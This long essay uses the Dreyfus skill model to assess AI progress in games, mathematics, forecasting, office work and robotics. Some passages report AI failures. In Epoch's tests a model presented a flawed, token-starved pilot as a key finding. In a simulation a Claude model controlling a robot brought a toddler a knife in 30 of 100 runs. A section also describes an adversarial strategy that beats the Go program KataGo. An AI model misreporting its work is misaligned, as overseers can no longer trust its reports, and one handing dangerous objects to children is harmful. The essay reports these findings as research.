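Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrated the theory with learning to drive. *Novices* follow rules about things anyone can recognize, such as shifting into second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. On a hill or with a heavy load, this may stall the car. *Advanced beginners* have heard enough engines to follow looser advice, such as shifting down when the motor sounds strained. No list of the sound's features could replace the examples they learned from.

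As drivers gain experience, they notice more things than they can deal with. *Competent* drivers cope by choosing what to pay attention to. On a curved off-ramp, they attend to their speed and ignore the gears, consider the road surface and how much of a hurry they are in, and decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. *Proficient* drivers on the same curve in the rain feel at once that they are going too fast, but still have to decide what to do about it. *Experts* lift their foot off the accelerator and press the brake by the right amount without having to decide.

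To show that experts don't depend on reasoning, the Dreyfus brothers had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result is striking, but it comes from a single player. Deliberate thought does help experts. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones.

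The theory explains why interviewing experts is a poor way to build a program. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, note that experienced cooks often find it hard to break a familiar dish down into steps for a beginner. An expert who has to state rules will tend to produce the ones beginners use, so the program will perform like a well-drilled beginner. The brothers allowed for exceptions, such as a 1980s program that worked out which components a customer's computer needed and did it as well as anyone. They explained that there were so many combinations that even experienced technicians had to reason step by step.

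### Deep Blue looked ahead

Chess was the brothers' main example of intuitive skill, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue considered its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on, usually for about a dozen half-moves and much further in sharp positions. It scored the resulting positions with a formula that combined thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. It picked the move that led to the best score if both sides played as well as possible. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so in the five seconds Kaplan had for each move, it could have examined a billion.

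Hubert Dreyfus replied on American television that chess is cut off from the rest of life, so programmers can describe it completely and a machine can in principle go through all the possibilities. He was right that this method would not extend to everyday situations, where nobody can list all the possible actions. Deep Blue played nothing like Kaplan, so it did not disprove the Dreyfus brothers' account of human skill.

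The brothers' prediction about rules fared worse. They had expected programs built on hand-written knowledge to fall short of experts in any field where people rely on intuition, and Deep Blue's formula contained a lot of such knowledge, some of it from grandmasters. They could reply that search made the difference, which is mostly true, but then their prediction holds only where a machine can't search enough to make up for crude rules, and it is hard to know in advance where that is.

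### AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to judge

Search alone was not enough to play the board game Go well. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. Strong players often say only that a group of stones looks thin or heavy. Programs with hand-written rules stayed at amateur level for decades.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the move turned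 out to be very strong.

AlphaZero (2017) did without human games altogether. It started with only the rules and taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes a position and produces two things, a probability P for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to decide where to look ahead, and repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

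Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the program has found for that move so far, n is how often it has explored the move, N is the number of explorations of all moves, and c is a constant. In a made-up example, c is 1 and N is 100. A move with P = 0.4 and Q = 0.5 that the program has explored 60 times scores 0.57. A less promising move with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.4, explored only three times, scores 0.65, so the program explores it next. An unexplored move with P = 0.001 scores about 0.01, so the program hardly explores it. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match how often the search explored each move, and its estimates better match who won.

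AlphaZero needed about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. It then beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, in a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and 6 losses. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

This supports the Dreyfus brothers' view of skill. The program learned from a huge number of cases to make judgments that nobody had managed to write down as rules. Looking ahead still mattered, as it does for grandmasters. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built just before AlphaZero, was about as strong when it played its network's first choice without looking ahead as the early version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With search, the program was far stronger than any human.

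AlphaZero also counts against the necessity claim, at least for games. Stuart Dreyfus wrote that people seem to become proficient if, and only if, they absorb experience in an "embodied, atheoretical way". In his account, learners have to feel elated by their successes and brood over their mistakes. He cited Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses stopped improving if they were not emotionally involved. The philosopher John Haugeland had remarked that chess machines achieve their goal without caring about winning, and AlphaZero doesn't seem to care either. In the theory, though, emotions serve to strengthen approaches that succeed and weaken those that fail. AlphaZero's training did the same with a number for a win, a draw or a loss. Stuart Dreyfus was well placed to see this, since he had written books on dynamic programming, one of the mathematical foundations of reinforcement learning.

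The judgment of such programs can have odd gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Researchers had found the strategy by training another program to look for weaknesses. A good human player would have noticed the danger. But KataGo still beats experts who don't know the trick, so its judgment is clearly very good, though not quite like theirs.

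### Proofs and forecasts

A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could accept all this and reply, as Hubert Dreyfus did, that games are closed worlds. Mathematics is less closed, because a mathematician with an open problem has no list of legal moves and has to sense which ideas are worth months of work.

AI systems are now extremely good at this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

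These systems must be choosing well what to try, more like AlphaZero than Deep Blue, which tried everything, because they use too little computing to go through all possible proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that a result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. A machine can sometimes refute a conjecture by checking many cases until it finds an exception, but only about a fifth of the AI results on djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Counterexamples also made up 21 percent of the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so its system still fails most of the time.

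Some of the choices were inventive. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how in May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saw "clever new ideas" in the October results and expected mathematicians to find many uses for these ideas once they understood them.

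Forecasting is closer to Hubert Dreyfus's horse race. A forecaster has to notice which of the many facts in the news will affect the outcome, without a complete set of rules to rely on. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won this forecasting contest before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on another set of questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. So machines can now pick out the relevant facts about as well as professionals, at least when someone else has chosen the question.

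### Work that an employer would send back

The same generation of models does much worse at some ordinary office work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

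An earlier round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed its chart with information, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. These mistakes closely resemble the brothers' description of learners who recognize many relevant things but have no sense of which are important.

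*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested a narrower kind of judgment by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, in 92 pairs that experts had labeled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The labels are also opinions, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked. Still, these results show no sign of the rapid progress that models made in mathematics.

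### What separates the successes from the failures?

There are at least three possible explanations. Machines may do well where somebody can check the answer, where people have written down many examples, or where the skill doesn't depend on experience people get only by doing the job. The table is a rough classification, and some entries are debatable.

| Work | Can somebody check the answer? | Written examples | Learned mainly on the job? | How machines do |
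|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes, at once | Many, but AlphaZero used none | Yes, by playing | Better than any human |
| Open mathematical problems | Yes, once there is a proof | Many | Partly | Solved many famous ones |
| Forecasting | Yes, after the event | Many | Partly | About as well as professionals |
| Inventing a way to train AI | Yes, at some cost | Many | Largely | Far short of a good human method |
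| Epoch AI's staff work | Only by human judgment | Some | Largely | Below the staff standard |
| Choosing between safety proposals | Not yet | Few | Largely | Near chance |

The case for checkable answers is the strongest. A program can score millions of attempts at a game or a mathematical problem, which makes trial and error a practical way to train. After training, a system can also make a hundred attempts at a proof and keep the one that works. The program Lean had checked a complete proof for 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. But a model that prefers its own work to better work can't gain much from making a hundred charts. Dreyfus made a similar point when he wrote that backgammon, unlike everyday life, has a score.

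However, a score isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models could run experiments and measure the results. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published method's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Perhaps each measurement was too expensive for learning by trial and error. The comparison was also demanding, since most human researchers don't invent a successful new method on request either.

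Written examples may matter more in mathematics than they seem to, because a published proof has to spell out its reasoning as few other kinds of work do. A favorite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a geometric object with a related one from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says that the trick, and two papers that use it, turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had learned through experience where the trick works, but his papers evidently gave the model enough to find new uses for it. By contrast, a frank comparison of two research proposals usually happens in a meeting and is never published. Collins would call this knowledge that people could state but haven't.

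This explanation doesn't easily account for AlphaZero, which had no examples, or the crowded chart, for which the model had many. Machine learning also has an enormous literature, yet the models in Owen and Bye's test couldn't match a single good paper. A defender could answer that papers are poor material for learning what to try next, because they report what worked and leave out the dozens of ideas researchers tried and dropped.

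The explanation closest to the Dreyfus brothers' view is that these jobs require first-hand experience. Researchers who have been embarrassed by a faulty experiment learn to suspect the setup before they announce a discovery. That advice presumably appeared many times in GPT-6 Astra's training data, but the model didn't apply it. Epoch's staff have also spent months or years learning what their colleagues will accept. A model starts each task without that knowledge, and a talented new employee might also do badly in the first week.

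The speed of improvement is a problem for this view. Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements in the October round, and Fable 5.2 met 82 percent in November. If the two rounds are comparable, most of that gain can't have come from working at Epoch. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. But Fable 5.2 still failed every task, and meeting the remaining requirements might take experience on the job.

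Even if experience is what the models lack, they wouldn't necessarily need a body to get it. Software can run experiments, read reviewers' objections and learn from both. A research group could test this by giving one copy of a model several years of the group's messages, rejected drafts and reviewers' comments to read, and training another copy on the outcomes of projects it carried out itself. If the first copy began to produce acceptable work, that would suggest the models had mostly lacked access to unpublished writing. If only the second did, the Dreyfus brothers would have been right that experts have to learn by doing, but not that they need a body to do so.

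## Why did robots fall behind, and are they catching up?

Machines have had much more trouble with work that requires hands and feet than with games or proofs, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

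He still expected robots to catch up. His 1999 timetable had a new generation of general-purpose robots arriving about every ten years.

| Due around | Brainpower | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Simple programmed chores, such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage |
| 2020 | Mouse | Adapt to their work and learn from training |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them |
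| 2040 | Human | Reason, generalize and converse |

The first generation did not arrive on time. By 2010 people could buy a robot that vacuumed, but not one that also dusted and took out the garbage. That year researchers at Berkeley got a $400,000 robot, the PR2, to fold towels it had never handled. It folded all 50, taking about 25 minutes per towel.

Moravec had based his dates on computing power, and computers were ahead of his schedule. The fastest desktop processors of 2010 carried out more than 100 billion instructions a second, the speed he had expected mouse-level robots to reach in 2020. Either he badly underestimated how much power the chores required, or power was not the main obstacle.

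The abilities also arrived out of order. By the early 2020s robots commonly learned to walk by practicing in simulation, and language models now reason and converse well before the date he predicted. But taking out the garbage in an ordinary home, which he expected from the first generation of robots, is still a research problem.

Other forecasters did worse. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of missed predictions. In one, a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In another, a South Korean minister in 2005 expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

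### Why is movement so hard to teach?

Moravec's explanation, like Brooks's, was evolution. Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are superb at moving but only passable at reasoning.

The age of a skill doesn't determine how hard it is for machines. Animals have recognized things by sight for hundreds of millions of years, but neural networks could do it well by the mid-2010s, a decade before they solved famous mathematical problems. Walking is far older than using tools, yet robots walk much better than they use tools. The evolutionary explanation accounts better for why the difficulty surprised people, since seeing seemed easy because nobody remembers learning to do it.

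The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that the paradox mostly reflects what AI researchers have chosen to work on. But that can't fully explain why robot hands fell behind. Brooks points out that Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, and that researchers have worked on robot hands ever since.

A shortage of data explains more. In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read it all. The same year, the company Physical Intelligence trained a leading robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of recorded robot movement, or a little over one year. The roboticist Ken Goldberg did a similar calculation and called the result a 100,000-year data gap. The comparison is loose, because an hour of robot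 data contains pictures as well as movements and because π0 started from a model that had already learned from web text and images. Companies are also collecting robot data faster, and by late 2025 Generalist AI had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years.

The gap exists because people publish their writing on the web but don't record how hard their fingers press. People have to produce robot data deliberately, usually by guiding a robot through the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times. Walking was easier because engineers can simulate a stiff leg on firm ground fairly accurately, so robots could practice in simulation without anyone guiding them. A wet sponge or a shirt sleeve is much harder to simulate.

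Robot hands are poor. Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and according to Brooks nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. But hardware can't be the main obstacle to ordinary chores, because robots with these grippers can do a great deal when a person controls them. In 2024, researchers at Stanford cooked a three-course meal by controlling a $32,000 robot that had two-finger grippers.

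Finally, a robot often can't undo its mistakes. Someone who gets a silly answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a dropped glass stays broken. Chores also have many steps. A 96 percent success rate would be excellent on a written test, but a robot that gets each step right that often, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a ten-step job only 66 percent of the time. To finish 99 percent of such jobs, it has to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

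### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

Several builders of humanoid robots hoped to close the data gap with video. Figure announced in 2025 that it would teach its robots from everyday first-person footage. Tesla had workers fold T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks wrote his September 2025 essay largely to argue against these plans.

His main evidence is about touch. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed by an anesthetic, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match lying on the table and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and other nerve endings detect stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. A video of a hand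 at work shows its movements but captures almost none of this information.

Brooks added that engineers had spent generations learning to record, transmit and play back sound and pictures, and that learning systems for speech and images built on this work. Nobody has done the same for touch. He also thought builders were teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems learn which movement to make given what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas a person reaching for keys at the bottom of a bag seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

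This would explain why towels and T-shirts are so popular in robot videos. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observed that a robot can fold laundry by pinching, pulling and letting go. It can see whether it is holding the cloth, and an error of one to three centimeters does no harm. Holson proposed fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

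The match film doesn't quite show that dexterity requires touch. The woman did light the match, but her method depended on touch because she had learned it with feeling in her fingers. A machine that never had touch might learn another method. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that skeptics had also thought language models lacked the right kind of data, yet the models became fluent. The same reader added that the comparison might fail because there is no internet full of dexterity data to learn from.

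Figure, a robot builder, has answered that a humanoid can copy what it sees people do because it has roughly the same viewpoint and joints as a person. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence took up Holson's challenge. Its robots, which have simple grippers and rely on cameras, got through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan, though not on every attempt. These results count against the view that such tasks need humanlike touch, but they don't show that watching people is enough, because the company had trained the robots on recordings of people operating them.

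About two weeks after the essay, Figure announced its next robot, which had fingertip sensors that the company said could detect a weight of three grams, so Figure evidently did not think cameras alone were enough.

Brooks's position is also narrower than his title, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, suggests. When a reader proposed ultrasound, infrared and other sensors, he replied that he had nothing against them and was objecting to relying on ordinary cameras alone. When another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk, he answered that videos of her show a very different kind of dexterity from what factory or nursing work demands. Brooks has a stake in this argument, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. But he is probably right that ordinary cameras alone aren't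 enough, because even the robots that succeeded without touch sensors relied on recorded robot movements, which ordinary video doesn't provide.

### What Brooks forecast in 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about robots, cars and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. He reviewed them in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

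| Prediction | No earlier than | His assessment in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Five major cities in 2025, probably ten in 2026 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration yet |
| A robot that carries a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
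| A robot that helps old people physically with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030 | Still open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

He declared three of the 2028 predictions correct about eighteen months early. That judgment seems safe for the prediction about care of old people, because nobody can reliably demonstrate a machine that does several care tasks, so a product is unlikely to appear so soon.

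Brooks's record is good, but it is helped by the form of his predictions and by his knowledge of the field. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something arrives early, so it still counts as correct if the thing never arrives. Brooks thinks he was too optimistic. He had expected governments to pay for basic research on robots that care for the old, and they mostly didn't. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he correctly expected something big in AI around 2023 but had no idea that it would be language models.

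In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks now makes the bolder prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". "Pathetic" is hard to score, and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly before then. A clearer test would be whether a robot that customers can buy can do Holson's fifteen tasks at a child's speed.

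### Demonstrations and jobs

Robots in late 2026 are much more impressive in demonstrations than in regular use, with one big exception. A company can demonstrate a robot when it is working well, in a room arranged for it, but a robot that customers rely on every day has to cope with bad light, unfamiliar objects and its own mistakes.

Driverless taxis are the exception. By the end of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving about 450,000 paid rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars do have human helpers, whom Brooks divides into three groups. Customer agents answer calls from passengers. Remote staff look at a car's camera images and tell it, for instance, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

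A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the cars depended on the remote staff. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests came in faster than people could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks contrasts this with his own company's robots, which have no remote staff. Those robots can also get human help, though, because any of the customer's warehouse workers can grab one and redirect it.

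Driving is mixed evidence for the idea that robots lag because they lack touch. Machines have learned to drive, even though it is physical work that demands extreme reliability. But driving requires them to avoid touching things, and fleets of cars collect road data automatically. The people who help the cars mostly supply common sense about unusual situations, along with physical help when a door is left open.

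Humanoids do a few narrow jobs. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over eleven months, and Agility Robotics reported that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest Brooks overstated the case when he wrote on New Year's Day 2026 that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. He had a stronger case about homes, noting that companies planned to have a person operate the robot remotely.

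Google DeepMind's latest result is more than a demonstration but less than regular work. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid called Apollo 2 used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time.

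That success rate is good for a humanoid in a real factory, but Google DeepMind called the project a proof of concept. It did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. If the rate is per bracket and the robot handles two a minute, someone has to deal with a mistake about every twelve minutes. A commenter quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) said that the other 4 percent is what matters on an assembly line.

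Results on other tasks are much more uneven. The table combines Google DeepMind's November figures, which 智东西 reported, with its July figures for the previous model, which come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Task | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Take a mug off its hook and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
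| Sweep trash into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Tie a trash bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

The two light-bulb tasks require the same knowledge about bulbs, but to screw one in, the robot also has to line up the thread and push just hard enough for it to catch, which people do largely by feel. This is roughly what Brooks would expect. But the jump from 0 to 93 percent on the toolbox lid shows how quickly a particular failure can disappear.

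Robots have become much better at folding laundry since one took 25 minutes to fold a towel. In November 2025 a Physical Intelligence robot folded laundry for more than two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it, and another made espresso for 13 hours. Robots running an earlier model from the company, π0.5, had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. These are strong demonstrations, and the long runs are better evidence than short videos. But the tidying robots moved on wheels and could not have climbed stairs, so they don't refute what Brooks wrote about getting around almost any home.

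### From words to movements

Much of this progress came from machines that had first learned from text and pictures. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to choose what a robot should do next. The model could infer that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, and that a placemat would be a bad substitute (Williams 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

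The language model had no information about what was in the room, so SayCan also used estimates from the robot. For each skill the robot had learned, SayCan multiplied the language model's estimate that the skill would be a useful next step by the robot's estimate, learned from practice, that it could carry out the skill from where it was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after a spill the language model gives "find a vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. The robot sees a sponge but no vacuum cleaner, so its estimates are 0.02 and 0.9. The products are 0.01 and 0.36, so the robot goes for the sponge. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable series of skills for 84 percent of 101 requests and completed 74 percent of the requests.

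SayCan could choose to pick up the sponge, but a separate program had to turn that choice into movements, which was the harder part. In 2023 Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, did both with one network. The researchers started with a model that could already answer questions about pictures because it had learned from text and images on the web. They then trained it on 130,000 recordings of a robot at work, each with an instruction, camera images and the movements that followed.

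RT-2 controls a robot by writing movements as if they were words. It represents each movement by how far the gripper moves in three directions, how far it turns about three axes and how far it closes, plus a signal for when to stop. It divides each range into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers. If the gripper can move up to five centimeters forward or back at a time (an invented figure), each step is about 0.4 millimeters, and two centimeters forward is step 179. The network learns to predict "179" the way a language model learns to predict "melted". After the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the network predicts the next string.

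Because the same network handled words and movements, the robot could act on things it had learned only from the web. Asked to pick up the extinct animal from a group of toys, it took the dinosaur, although none of the robot recordings involved extinction. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded about 62 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as its predecessor. But the researchers found that learning from the web gave the robot no new movements, so it had to pick up the dinosaur with a movement from the recordings.

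RT-2 was also slow. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later systems usually divide the work between a large network that interprets the scene and a small, fast one that produces the movements. π0, which works this way, produces 50 commands a second. Some systems also plan in words. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), someone asks a robot to sort laundry by color. The model first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one, then that it should pick up the red sweater, and then how to move the arm.

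π0.5 is the clearest evidence that this borrowing works. Its developers had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in around 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, such as captioned web images or recordings of quite different robots. The model could still tidy a kitchen that wasn't in its training data.

### Language models at the controls

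In September 2026 general-purpose language models began to control robots without a special robot model in between. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model painted a good likeness on the fifth attempt. Other people soon used it to slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot. Unlike earlier language models, Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should go. But it paused for seconds at a time to think, and Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet, though it had shocked people in the field.

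The best test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model got five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Partial progress earned part of the score, but an episode counted as a success only if the model finished the task.

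| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

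The pattern mostly fits the idea that these models can work out what to do but lack the dexterity to do it. The melody and the sum take some thought, but the robot only has to press a key or slide a bead. A shirt is harder to handle because it changes shape as the robot lifts it. The conveyor task is an exception because it requires both timing and a close fit, although a simulated part is probably easier to fit than a real one.

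The contrast is starker on real arms. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When someone had it control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds because the model was too slow. Anthropic similarly found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move.

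Another study compared four language models with a model built for robots, in simulation. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but that all four were worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

Progress is very fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. Across five sets of tasks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. But the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

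Playground calculates that the figure would reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the company sells evaluations, so it benefits from the excitement. But even the slower projection implies steady improvement in the area where Brooks expects very little.

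### What carries over, and what doesn't

Knowledge of goals, plans and objects carries over well from text and pictures to robots, but knowledge of force, timing and touch carries over poorly. A web page may have instructions to tighten a jar lid until it is snug, but neither the page nor a photograph of the jar conveys what snug feels like.

Robots also sometimes fail to act on common sense that their models have. In the RoboColiseum tests, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it in an awkward place. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot easily. Any language model can explain what pot handles are for, so the model failed to use knowledge it had, as with the advice to walk to the car wash.

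Bhamidipaty and colleagues found more serious cases when they put five Claude models into six everyday situations, first described in words and then simulated, with the model controlling a robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in the written version, but in the simulation Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. They attribute much of the trouble to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A model can correctly state that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognize that it is holding one, or that the small figure in front of it is a toddler.

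Engineers reversed the order Brooks had proposed, and machines trained on text learned to converse and reason first. Roboticists have since used those machines to give robots much of the common sense they had lacked, which is further evidence against the route claim. So far, most of the benefit has gone from language models to robots. If training on robots made language models noticeably better at reasoning, part of the route claim would regain support, but none of these results suggest that it does.

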